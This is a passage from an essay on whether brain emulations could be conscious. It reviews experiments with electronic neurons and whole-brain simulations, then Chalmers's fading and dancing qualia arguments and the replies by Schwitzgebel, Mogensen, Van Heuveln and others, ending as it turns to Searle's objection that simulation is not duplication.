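A stricter test is to connect an artificial neuron to living ones and let them affect each other. Szücs, Varona and colleagues (2000) did this in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, using the small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. They built an analogue electronic neuron that produced the same bursting patterns as the lobster's cells, and connected it to living neurons through a two-way artificial synapse whose strength they could adjust. When the living neurons had lost their normal rhythm, adding the electronic neuron restored it.

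This is better evidence of a shared functional role than a prediction score is, because the electronic part had to respond to the living cells and influence them in turn. It matched the timing of the bursts and the rhythm of the group. Whether the rhythm appeared depended on the strength and sign of the connection, which the experimenters set. The device had no cell chemistry, so it could not release neurotransmitter or respond to hormones as a neuron does, and it didn't grow or need food.

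Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, matched single cells more closely. They recorded neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and from the circuits that control breathing. From these recordings they estimated the properties of the cells' ion channels and built analogue circuits that reproduced the individual currents. The circuits responded almost identically to the living neurons under a wide range of injected currents. They model a neuron at roughly the level of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, reproducing the voltage throughout a spike and its timing. The researchers compared the circuits with recordings but did not install them in a brain.

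*ReplaceNet* describes a spiking network, assisted by special hardware, that is meant to take over from a group of living neurons in real time. Before attempting any replacement, the researchers tested whether the network could predict the group's spikes. They trained it on 8 minutes of each 10-minute recording and tested it on the other 2. Across the first ten recordings, its accuracy averaged about 76 to 79 per cent on a correlation-based score. This score doesn't show how other living cells would fare if they had to rely on the network.

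These experiments make it plausible that a circuit can perform a neuron's electrical function in a small group of cells. A pyramidal cell in the cortex has thousands of inputs, and a replacement would have to respond to them in the right combinations, send spikes to thousands of other cells, and change with experience. It might also have to reproduce chemical signals and the effects of the cell's electric field on its neighbours. Thought experiments about replacing a whole brain start from the assumption that the replacements can do all of this.

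### One extra spike

Even a perfect model of a brain would not produce the same spikes as the original for long. Tiny differences between the two would grow, and random events, such as the release of neurotransmitter, would keep adding new ones. In the cortex, a single spike is enough to make the two diverge.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, found that one extra spike in a neuron led to about 28 additional spikes among the cells it connects to, in the part of the rat cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. If each of those spikes had the same effect, there would be 784 extra spikes at the next step and almost 22,000 at the step after that. In a working brain, inhibition limits total activity, so the growth can't continue at this rate. But limiting the total doesn't restore the original pattern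 of spikes, so the brain's activity stays different from what it would have been without the extra spike.

London and colleagues calculated from this amplification that a neuron's voltage must vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. In the integrate-and-fire example from the previous section, a difference of 2.2 millivolts would move the spike by about 9 milliseconds.

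*Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* notes that single cortical neurons can fire very reliably when stimulated directly in a dish, and that their variability in a living animal largely reflects the activity of the cells around them. A model that predicts an isolated cell very well can therefore predict the same cell poorly in a brain, because the errors of thousands of other model cells also affect it.

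London and colleagues took their result to suggest that the cortex relies mainly on firing rates, because individual spike times would be too noisy to carry information reliably. The cortex could instead use large, fast events in which many inputs arrive together, but they rarely saw any. If they are right, coarser models of the cortex lose less than one might expect. However, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found much less noise in mice that were actively using their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came within brief periods, milliseconds long, after a touch, and the number of spikes often varied as little as is theoretically possible. How much noise a copy may add therefore seems to depend on the cells and on what the animal is doing.

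Stimulating one neuron in a rat's cortex can be enough to make the animal respond, a finding that *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* (Bernardi, Doron and colleagues, 2021) takes as its starting point. An irregular current is more likely to produce a response than a constant one. So two copies of a brain that differ in the activity of one cell may occasionally behave differently.

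Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, under which a copy's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, therefore requires a statistical match, in which the copy produces each possible pattern of activity about as often as the brain would. Teeter and colleagues apply a version of this to single cells when they compare a model's error with the cell's own variation between repeats. For a network, one would compare firing rates, the variability of spikes, correlations between neurons, and responses to stimuli and artificial disturbances.

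How closely a simulation matches a real brain depends a good deal on which measures researchers choose. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, built a spiking simulation of 34 areas in one human hemisphere, representing each area by one square millimetre of cortex. It has 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses. After the researchers strengthened the connections between areas, the simulation reproduced some statistics of human spiking and some of the correlations between areas seen in brain scans. But the program assigns synapses at random within each population of cells, so any two excitatory neurons in the same layer of the same area are statistically interchangeable. The simulation could therefore match the average human cortex on every measure in the study without containing any person's memories.

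A copy of a particular brain has to match the probabilities that follow from that brain's present state, including how they would change if a given neuron fired or stayed silent. These probabilities are hard to measure. An experimenter can give an isolated cell the same current 13 times, but can't reset a whole brain to the same state for each trial, because it remembers the earlier ones.

### From worms to humans

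The most complete data come from *C. elegans*, a one-millimetre worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Two simulations, OpenWorm and the newer BAAIWorm, combine the wiring with models of the worm's neurons and body, and the simulated worm can move. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025), who led the project behind *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, calls the resulting behaviour "limited and often inaccurate".

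A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly a signal passes from one neuron to another, or all the routes it can take. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from what models based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also signal by releasing molecules that act on cells they aren't directly connected to. If wiring is a poor guide to signalling in an animal with about 300 neurons, a simulation of a larger brain based mainly on its wiring needs careful testing.

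The fruit fly has given better results on specific tasks. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a spiking simulation based on the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain. Schons puts it at more than 127,000 neurons, while Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives 140,000. The researchers sent artificial sugar signals into the simulated taste neurons and let the activity spread. According to Asimov Press, the firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The researchers also checked the model against what biologists knew about the circuits for feeding and grooming. This shows that the wiring, together with whether each connection excites or inhibits, is enough to predict some of the activity in these pathways. Success with feeding and grooming is not evidence that the same model would get walking, fighting, courtship or learning right.

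A simulated fly can walk without a working simulated brain. NeuroMechFly is a detailed virtual body that can walk, groom itself and fly towards things it sees. Schons reported that, as of October 2025, its movements came from control programs inspired by biology, and its developers still planned to connect it to simulated neurons. Anyone who claims that a brain simulation is controlling a virtual fly therefore has to specify which parts of the movement come from the neurons and which come from the controller. If the controller can already generate walking, adding a few simulated neurons to start and steer it could produce a very convincing video.

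Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can record much of the brain at once. The simZFish simulation connects a simple network to a virtual body and reproduces how the larvae swim in response to what they see. ZAPBench, a forecasting test, uses recordings of more than 70,000 neurons. A model receives their past activity and has to predict what comes next. This partly avoids the problem of divergence, because each prediction starts from what the real neurons have just done. But a model could do well by learning statistical patterns without reproducing the causes of the activity.

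In mammals, the data do not cover the whole brain. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, while a whole mouse brain has some 70 million neurons. In 2020, a group at the Allen Institute simulated about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex and adjusted the connections until the firing resembled recordings from living mice. Part of the resemblance therefore came from the adjustment, and the model can be tested only against recordings that the researchers did not use to adjust it.

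In 2025, Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues described a much larger simulation in *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation*. They modeled the entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model combined a realistic number of cells with biologically detailed neurons, whereas earlier work usually had to sacrifice some of one for the other. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so most of the wiring had to be inferred. The simulation is therefore only weak evidence that its results resemble the brain activity of any mouse, though it is strong evidence that computers can handle a calculation of this size.

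The same is true at human scale. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. Asimov Press reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and MRI can't show individual cells. They also limited each neuron to an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Pronold and colleagues warn that cutting the number of synapses is likely to change the correlations between neurons' activity, which a simulation would have to reproduce to match a brain statistically.

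Schons concluded in 2025 that no existing brain model was fully accurate biologically. His minimum standard for a faithful emulation includes

- a verified wiring diagram of every neuron;
- neurons divided into compartments, with a time resolution of milliseconds or less;
- different types of neurons and other cells;
- connections that grow and disappear;
- chemical systems that adjust the activity of many neurons at once;
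- a virtual body.

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing simulations on ten dimensions and found that none scored highly on all of them. Most of the simulations leave out the chemical systems almost entirely.

There is too little data to fit the models or check them, so better computers alone won't solve the problem. By the end of 2025, no one had simultaneously recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal. Researchers have come closest in larval zebrafish, where recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain, but these recordings mostly track calcium, which changes too slowly to show each spike. Zanichelli and colleagues also point out that very few datasets contain both the wiring and the activity of the same individual, and that several different models often fit recordings of an undisturbed brain equally well. To tell those models apart, experimenters have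 to activate or silence particular neurons and see which model responds as the brain does.

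## Does replacing neurons one at a time show that consciousness would survive?

Researchers have so far connected electronic neurons only to small living circuits, such as the one that drives a lobster's stomach. Philosophers have imagined a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly what the neurons did, until no living cell is left in the brain. They ask what would happen to the person's experience during the replacement.

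Chalmers bases two arguments for organizational invariance on replacing neurons one at a time, and credits earlier versions of the idea to Pylyshyn, Savitt, Cuda and Searle. Cuda (1985) was responding to Searle's claim that a device with a non-biological part for every neuron would copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

Much of the debate at the time relied on outlandish examples, such as Ned Block's population of China organized so that people played the part of neurons, and Searle's system of water pipes. Many people find it absurd that such things could feel anything. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that 100 billion neurons should, and yet they do. He thinks gradual replacement can help settle the debate because it relies less on intuitions about strange materials and more on how well people can tell what they are experiencing.

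### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. The fading qualia argument starts from the opponent's view and tries to derive something unbelievable from it:

1. Suppose that Robot, an all-silicon functional isomorph of a conscious person, has no experience at all.
2. A series of systems connects the person to Robot. Each has one more chip than the one before, and all of them are functional isomorphs of the person.
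3. Since the person is conscious and Robot isn't, experience must either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many.
4. It is very unlikely that replacing one neuron could extinguish a rich experience.
5. If experience fades, some system in between is conscious but badly wrong about what it is experiencing, although its reasoning works perfectly.
6. That is very unlikely too.
7. So Robot is probably conscious after all.

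For step 2, each chip needs converters that turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back into the signals the neuron would have sent. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, the surgeon can replace the converters between them with a digital connection. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, also matter, the surgeon replaces those too.

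Chalmers gives several reasons for step 4. A sudden end to experience would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any in known fundamental physics, and the point at which it happened would be arbitrary. One could also replace the critical neuron itself piece by piece, so that whether a person had any experience would depend on a few molecules. Finally, swapping the neuron and its chip back and forth would make a whole field of experience repeatedly disappear and return. This last point is weaker than the others. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that ordinary experience may come in separate frames with gaps between them. We wouldn't notice the gaps because we wouldn't be conscious during them.

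Steps 5 and 6 concern a system halfway along the series, which Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game where the original person would see bright red uniforms, hear a roaring crowd and have a throbbing headache, Joe sees a faded pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. But Joe is a functional isomorph of the original person, so he says that the red is dazzling and that his head is killing him, and he also believes it if judgement is a matter of functional organization.

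In familiar cases where experience fades, abilities fade too. Someone falling asleep stops responding normally, and a dog with poorer colour experience is also worse at telling colours apart, but Joe can still distinguish every shade of red. Some people with brain damage have Anton syndrome, in which they insist that they can see when they are blind. Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

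The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which someone takes away one grain of sand at a time and "proves" that a single grain is still a heap. Chalmers points out that he doesn't assume that one replacement can never make a difference. He considers the possibility that experience fades along the series, and rejects it because the person would then be wrong about their own experience. He concludes that the actual laws of nature probably don't allow fading, though he doesn't claim it is logically impossible.

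### A trapped patient

Searle described the replacement from the patient's point of view in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In one outcome he considered, the patient's mental life continues as before. In another, the patient gradually becomes paralysed. Chalmers points out that in this second case the chips have failed to copy the neurons' function, so the case has no bearing on Chalmers's principle.

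In the most disturbing outcome, experience shrinks while behaviour stays the same. The patient is going blind and wants to say so, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. This patient isn't mistaken about anything, so step 5 would be false.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce the horrified thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done in the intact brain, where they supported thoughts about basketball. The chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done, and Searle wouldn't want to say that silicon supports the new thoughts. Unless thoughts can change without a change in what the brain does, the patient can't be horrified. This seems a good answer to Searle's story, but it leaves open whether Joe is wrong about his experience.

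### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where the person sees red. The fading argument can't exclude this, because the systems in between could have intermediate colours that are just as vivid and just as distinct from one another. None of them would need to be badly wrong about their experience. Chalmers therefore offers a second argument, which he calls dancing qualia:

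1. Suppose that a person and their silicon isomorph look at the same apple, and that one experiences red and the other blue.
2. Compare the systems in which 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the brain is silicon. Some neighbouring pair must have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue.
3. Take one system from that pair, and install a silicon copy of the part in which the two differ. Add a switch that connects either the neural circuit or the silicon one to the rest of the brain.
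4. Flipping the switch makes the system essentially the same as its neighbour, so its experience changes noticeably, say from red to blue.
5. Both circuits play the same role, so the person notices nothing, however often someone flips the switch.
6. It is extremely unlikely that a rational person who is paying attention could miss such a change.
7. So functional isomorphs probably have the same experiences.

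The steps have to be small. If the switch changed half the brain, one might say that it created a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. Chalmers thinks that switching 20 or 25 per cent of the brain might still be acceptable. He admits that the argument doesn't exclude differences that are too slight to notice, that fall in parts of the visual field the person isn't attending to, or that depend on a system's history. A copy that runs at a different speed also can't swap circuits with the original, although one could test a version adjusted to the same speed. But he finds it implausible that experience would depend on the material only in these special cases.

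He also thinks that anyone who accepts that experience could change unnoticed has to worry about their own. The molecules in a brain change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same job. If experience depended on such details, colours might be changing before our eyes all the time. A biological naturalist can answer that replacing one molecule in a living cell with another is very different from replacing the cell with a chip, but they must then explain why only the second change affects experience.

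Chalmers originally considered dancing qualia the stronger argument. Mogensen reports that he has since come to prefer the fading one.

### Why a doubter need not believe Joe

Every system in the series gives the same reports by design, so the reports alone can't show whether experience is still there. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) presents this as a problem for anyone trying to convince a doubter. Schwitzgebel thinks functional copies of humans probably would be conscious, but he doesn't think the fading qualia argument shows it.

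The systems can be numbered from 0, the human, to N, Robot. The argument is for people who wonder whether Robot is conscious, and who therefore don't accept its claim to be conscious as good evidence. System N−1 differs from Robot by one neuron, so they should hardly trust its claim either, though they do trust the human's. The argument needs them to trust some system in between that may have faded experience, but they could extend their distrust from Robot towards the human just as reasonably as their trust from the human towards Robot.

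Schwitzgebel adds that it doesn't help the replacement argument to hold, as some philosophers do, that introspection (looking inward at one's own experience) can't go wrong. A doubter can then ask whether the partly replaced brains are really introspecting.

He also explains why they might make mistakes. In a deliberately crude model, one part of the brain is responsible for introspection. It uses signals from the visual areas to judge whether a red experience is going on. If the visual areas are silicon and no longer produce experience, they still send the same signals, because the surgeon chose chips that would. The introspecting part then makes a mistake without malfunctioning. The same explanation applies to dancing qualia. People are good at judging the colour of a tree, but not if someone has placed a device in front of it that converts red light into green.

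Chalmers insists that Joe has no functional pathology. But according to Mogensen, Block objected in 2023 that this begs the question by counting something as a pathology only if it changes functional organization. Joe's introspection receives misleading signals from the replaced areas, which could reasonably count as something going wrong. Mogensen accepts this criticism, but he still finds Joe's situation bizarre and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

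A functionalist might reply that human introspection has no better evidence. A commenter in the forum discussion *How to resist the fading qualia argument* points out that introspection responds only to a brain's causal structure, which a sufficiently detailed copy shares. The brain and the copy therefore reach the same beliefs about their experience in the same way, and it would be a surprising coincidence if only the brain's were true. But a method can be reliable in one setting and fail in another. A smoke alarm that detects airborne particles works well where only fires produce them, but gives false alarms near a fog machine. Similarly, if causal structure and experience have always occurred together in living brains, introspection could be reliable there and wrong in a silicon copy.

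The fading argument therefore shows what a doubter has to accept, but gives little reason to stop doubting. Someone who denies that Robot is conscious already accepts that its sincere-sounding reports are false. The fading argument adds that a conscious being could be just as wrong. Chalmers is right that this is harder to accept, because if Robot is unconscious, nobody is there to be mistaken. But Schwitzgebel's model makes a conscious being's error less mysterious.

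### A change that nobody experiences

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) object in *Let's Dance!* that a system's experience can change without the system experiencing the change. They call the whole system CarboBob when the switch connects Bob's own visual cortex, and SiliBob when it connects the silicon copy. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. Chalmers's argument works only if the system that has just been switched on experiences the difference, and they find nothing in his description that shows it would.

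They think SiliBob wouldn't notice the change, because of how memory works. Noticing that a colour has changed plausibly requires remembering the earlier one. But the brain reconstructs a past visual experience using some of the same machinery that produced it, including the visual cortex, rather than retrieving a stored sample of red. When SiliBob remembers the apple, the silicon cortex does the reconstructing, so the remembered apple is blue too, and as far as SiliBob can tell, it always has been.

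Van Heuveln and colleagues extend the argument to a more extreme case, in which the switch instantly destroys Bob's entire brain and creates a silicon one in the corresponding state. The new brain would be physically the same if the old one had never existed, so it can't contain an experience of changing from the old one. They argue that swapping only the visual cortex is no different.

Their argument assumes that what someone experiences at a given moment depends only on the physical state at that moment. Some experiences, such as seeing something move, might instead depend on a short stretch of brain activity. If so, a stretch in which the switch is flipped would contain both neural and silicon activity, making it physically different from one without a flip. The person might then see a flicker but be unable to report or remember it, which is the kind of unnoticed change Chalmers finds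 incredible.

Schwitzgebel suggests a similar explanation for the case in which the surgeon duplicates the machinery of introspection. The experienced colours differ, but the person has no concept or memory that could register the difference. People already miss small changes, such as when a shade of maroon looks slightly different after a blink. A change from red to blue is much larger, but the person would still miss it if nothing in the brain could record it. The dancing qualia argument therefore depends on an assumption about memory and introspection that its opponents can reasonably reject.

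### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

All of these replies grant that the chips work, but Parra (2025) disputes this in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*. He once considered the idea of such neurons an important reason to care about digital consciousness, but now thinks it doesn't survive scrutiny. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2024), an earlier version of Mogensen's 2025 paper, cites Rosa Cao's work on the more specific problem of making neurons and silicon parts interact properly while keeping the same functional organization. Other critics appeal to the biology of living cells, and if they are right, there may be no silicon isomorph of a brain.

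Chalmers replies that this wouldn't make his principle false, because the principle wouldn't apply to silicon. He is right, but the principle would then be irrelevant to the machines people most want to know about.

Chalmers thinks a purely practical difficulty, such as too little room in the skull for the chips, has little philosophical importance. Gradual replacement would presumably still be possible between some systems made of different materials, and it would be odd if organizational invariance held only for those systems.

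A defender of the thought experiment can also change what is replaced or what the chip does. If no chip can stand in for a whole neuron, the surgeon could replace one synapse or ion channel at a time. If a chip leaves out something that affects other cells, such as a slow chemical signal, the engineer can add it. An objection based on a missing function therefore defeats the thought experiment only if no device could perform that function.

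But each addition changes what the argument supports. If a working replacement has to track the chemistry inside every synapse, the conclusion applies only to copies that do so, not to the much simpler chips most people imagine. Some functions may be hard to separate from the material that performs them. A part that releases real neurotransmitter, takes up nutrients and repairs itself as a cell does would be hard to call non-living.

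The thought experiment assumes that something other than a neuron can play a neuron's whole role, which no experiment has shown for a neuron in a human cortex. It isn't circular, because it doesn't assume that playing that role is enough for consciousness.

### Borderline consciousness

Chalmers considers whether experience would end suddenly or fade gradually. Some systems in the series might instead be borderline cases, like a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. There would be no definite fact about whether these systems are conscious.

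A very faint pain is still definitely a pain, so an experience can be dim without being a borderline case of consciousness. If consciousness has no borderline cases, even a gradual fading must end with a sharp step from the faintest experience to none. Mogensen notes that Chalmers seems to allow such a step, since the jump he finds incredible is from a vivid experience to nothing.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, Searle and Michael Tye, think consciousness can't have borderline cases. On their view, either there is something it is like to be a system or there isn't, and even the faintest experience is enough to make a system conscious. Mogensen cites Michael Antony (2008) and Jonathan Simon (2017) as rare explicit arguments for this view, and thinks a 2023 paper by Hall raises serious problems for these arguments.

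Schwitzgebel defended the idea of borderline consciousness in a 2023 paper, though he admits that it is difficult or impossible to imagine. This difficulty is weak evidence against it. Imagining a case from the inside means imagining having some experience, which makes it a clear case of consciousness, so people would fail to imagine a borderline case even if there were many.

The main argument for borderline cases of consciousness comes from evolution. Humans descend from single-celled organisms through billions of years of small changes. If some things are conscious, others are not, and the boundary is sharp, then at some point an unconscious parent had a conscious child that differed from it only slightly. Mogensen, Schwitzgebel and Peter Godfrey-Smith all find this too implausible to believe. Mogensen adds that nearly every mainstream theory links consciousness to a physical process with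 vague boundaries. What counts as brain activity is vague, for example, so someone who thinks consciousness is a kind of brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases.

This makes borderline cases plausible without proving that they exist, because a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. A rope may hold as the load on it increases and then snap. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez proposed something like this for the replacement series in 2024. As Mogensen describes it, they let H stand for the vividness of experience and L for a value that corresponds to the number of active neurons, with H changing over time according to

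dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

Vividness, H, settles where the right-hand side is zero. A stable vivid state exists at H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2 as long as L is above −0.25. L can be negative, so it can't be a simple count of neurons. H settles at 1 when L is 0, at about 0.85 when L is −0.2, and approaches 0.71 as L nears −0.25. Just below −0.25, the vivid state no longer exists and H can only fall to 0, so a tiny loss of neurons can end a fairly vivid experience.

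Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness follows such an equation. H also passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls. During that time, however short, the person would have a faded experience while reporting a vivid one, so the problem with Joe would return.

### Fractions of an experience

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that experience can vary in quantity without varying in quality. On his view, two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one, and in cases between one brain and two, the number of experiences can be a fraction. As Mogensen explains it, this means that during gradual replacement Joe's headache feels just like the original person's, but there is less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain in a room with one headache sufferer than in a room with two.

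Joe would then be right about how his headache feels. He couldn't detect the smaller quantity by introspection, just as nobody can tell by introspection whether someone elsewhere has an identical headache.

Mogensen replies that one still has to say what happens at the end of the series. If every reduction in quantity preserves the quality of the experience, Robot is conscious. If the quality stays the same until it disappears at the last step, qualia vanish suddenly after all.

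Bostrom's view may be stronger than this suggests. Suppose the quantity of experience is proportional to the share of living neurons, and the brain has 86 billion of them. Replacing the last one would remove only one 86-billionth of the original quantity. The quality would disappear in a single step, but so does the colour of a shrinking drop of red paint, which stays equally red until the paint is gone. Chalmers's objection to jumps in natural laws is weaker if the law concerns quantity. It is still strange to think that a tiny fraction of a headache could feel exactly like a whole one.

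### When does a brain stop being a brain?

Mogensen's own answer allows that consciousness could require living neural tissue without either fading or ending suddenly as neurons are replaced. Suppose that the experience of the basketball game is a particular pattern of brain activity spread across many areas. The pattern stays the same as the surgeon replaces neurons, but after enough replacements it becomes indeterminate whether it still counts as brain activity. It is then also indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience. He definitely has no other experience in its place, so he never definitely sees a dull pink while claiming to see red.

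Supervaluationism, a common theory of vagueness, makes this more exact. Under this theory, a statement is true if it is true under every reasonable way of drawing a sharp line, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. Some versions add that a statement is truer the more of these ways make it true.

If, for illustration, any whole percentage from 30 to 70 were a reasonable minimum for the share of original neurons a brain must keep, there would be 41 possible thresholds.

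| Neurons left | Lines on which the system is still a brain | Does it have the experience? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41 of 41 | Yes |
| 60% | 31 of 41 | Indeterminate |
| 50% | 21 of 41 | Indeterminate |
| 40% | 11 of 41 | Indeterminate |
| 20% | 0 of 41 | No |

The statement "the system with 50 per cent has the experience and the one with 49 per cent doesn't" holds on only one of the 41 lines, so it isn't true. The same goes for every other neighbouring pair, so we can't truly say that any particular replacement ended the experience. But on every line some replacement ends it, so the general statement that such a replacement exists counts as true, even though no instance of it does. Mogensen acknowledges this, and some readers will suspect that the sudden end is still there but hidden.

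Other philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On their theory, a single replacement ends the experience. Mogensen argues that this is less absurd than Chalmers thinks. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing less hard on the pencil each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no longer a sentence on the page. Similarly, the activity that underlies an experience could degrade while the experience continues to represent the same bright colours, until there is no experience left.

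Mogensen adds that people usually examine an experience by attending to what it represents. Someone trying to inspect their experience of a blue sky, for example, ends up attending to the blue of the sky. If Joe's experience represents the same scene as the original person's, it is unsurprising that he doesn't notice that its carrier has degraded.

The comparison makes a sudden end easier to understand, but it doesn't fully answer Chalmers. Faint writing is harder to read, but Joe's brain activity works as well as ever, so it is unclear how it has degraded, other than by involving fewer living cells. And if Joe's experience is exactly as vivid as the original person's until the last moment, a law of nature still has to connect a tiny physical change with the complete loss of that experience.

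### Replacing vision first

The order of replacement creates another difficulty. Suppose the surgeon first replaces all the neurons that carry visual information and leaves the rest alone. Someone who thinks experience requires living tissue would naturally conclude that Joe still hears and feels but sees nothing. Joe would then be conscious and blind but convinced that he can see, which is the kind of error Mogensen wanted to avoid.

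He avoids it by assuming neural holism, his term for the view that the activity that carries sounds or smells is conscious only because it belongs to a larger pattern uniting everything the person is experiencing. On this view, replacing the visual neurons makes the larger pattern less clearly a pattern of brain activity, rather than removing one piece of experience and leaving the others intact. So either the whole experience is present, or none of it is, or it is indeterminate whether any of it is.

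People who lose their sight through brain damage still have other experiences, and Mogensen can explain why. Their remaining neurons form a complete living pattern that contains no visual information, whereas Joe's belong to a partly silicon pattern that still includes vision.

If experiences are identical to patterns of brain activity, neural holism follows from a broader view that the whole of a person's experience at a moment is more basic than its parts. That view would explain why a person's sights, sounds and feelings belong to a single experience, and Chalmers himself accepts it with some reservations. Some theories that connect consciousness with brain-wide activity also support neural holism.

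Other neuroscientists think that activity within the visual areas can be conscious by itself. If they are right, neural holism is probably false. But people could then have visual experiences that they can't report, which casts doubt on Chalmers's assumption that healthy, attentive people are generally right about their experience. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers's argument faces a problem either way, unless there is another reason to reject holism, and he acknowledges that there may be one.

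In the 2024 version, Mogensen writes that he is confident consciousness has vague boundaries but goes back and forth on whether holism is believable. His case is best seen as a consistent way for biological naturalists to resist the fading argument. It is not evidence that silicon lacks consciousness. Someone who already thinks the overall pattern matters more than its material will see no reason to care whether the pattern still counts as brain activity.

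### From chips to a program

Even setting these objections aside, the two arguments cover only replacements that preserve each part's causal role. Most artificial neurons built or simulated so far don't do this. Integrate-and-fire models, for example, only partly match the spike times of real cells. A brain full of such neurons would process signals differently and might well behave differently. The person might report duller colours or lose the ability to tell colours apart. Experience could then fade along with ability, as it does when someone falls asleep, without the person having to be mistaken about their own experience.

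Replacing parts larger than neurons raises the opposite problem. Suppose the surgeon replaces the whole visual cortex with one device that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain but works completely differently inside. The person would still report vivid colours, and the parts of the brain that form judgements would work as before. If these facts show that experience survives the replacement of single neurons, it is hard to see why they wouldn't show the same here, even if the device were an enormous lookup table. Someone who finds that conclusion unacceptable has a reason to distrust the original argument, unless they can give a separate reason to require a match at the level of neurons.

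The arguments also end with a brain made of separate chips, connected as the neurons were, whereas an ordinary computer running a simulation is organized differently. Aides writes in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that Chalmers means the thought experiments to show that a conscious computer is possible. To get from separate parts to a computer, Chalmers imagines tiny people doing the work of the neurons. They gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each part's state, until one person does everything. He thinks the system of records would have experiences if it preserved the original causal organization, but that the person doing the work would not share them.

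Merging two chips into a single processor can require storing an extra value. In one example, each chip stores a 0 or a 1, and at every step each takes on the value the other had just before. If chip A holds 1 and chip B holds 0, one step leaves A with 0 and B with 1. A single processor has to update the two values in turn. If it copies B's value into A and then A's new value into B, both end up as 0. To avoid this, it has to save A's old value first and use that for B. The processor then gives the right result every time, and changing A's or B's value changes later ones just as it would in the two chips.

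In one sense, then, merging preserves the causal organization, since the stored values depend on one another as the chips' states did. In another sense it doesn't, because the two chips acted on each other directly and at the same moment, whereas the stored values stay unchanged in memory until the processor updates them. With billions of neurons, almost all the stored values would be unchanging at any given moment.

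Chalmers could apply the fading argument to the merging steps too. The system's reports stay the same throughout, so if experience is lost, it must either vanish suddenly or fade while the system goes on claiming to have it. But the argument requires every system in the series to be a functional isomorph of the first, and his opponent disputes that merging preserves the relevant organization. Someone who thinks consciousness requires the parts to act on one another directly could accept that a brain of separate silicon chips is conscious and still deny that a program with the same outputs is.

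## Would a complete digital simulation of brain chemistry be conscious?

Suppose engineers have built the molecular simulation and it works. A computer stores numbers for all the molecules in a person's brain, updates them as the chemistry requires, and leaves out nothing that affects how the brain functions. When connected to a body, it moves and talks as the person might have. Anyone who still denies that it is conscious can't point to a missing hormone or a badly modelled synapse, and has to object to simulation itself.

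### Storms, milk and water pipes

Searle (1980) makes the classic objection in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He argues that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to soak anyone. His main subject was understanding, but he thinks people make the same mistake when they take simulated pain or love for the real thing.

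The comparison rests on Searle's claim that brains have the causal power to produce mental states because of their particular chemistry and structure, much as glands produce milk and leaves produce sugar. On his view, a program has no causal power of its own except to bring about its next stage when a machine runs it. The machine may also hum or heat up, but the same program could run on another machine that does neither.

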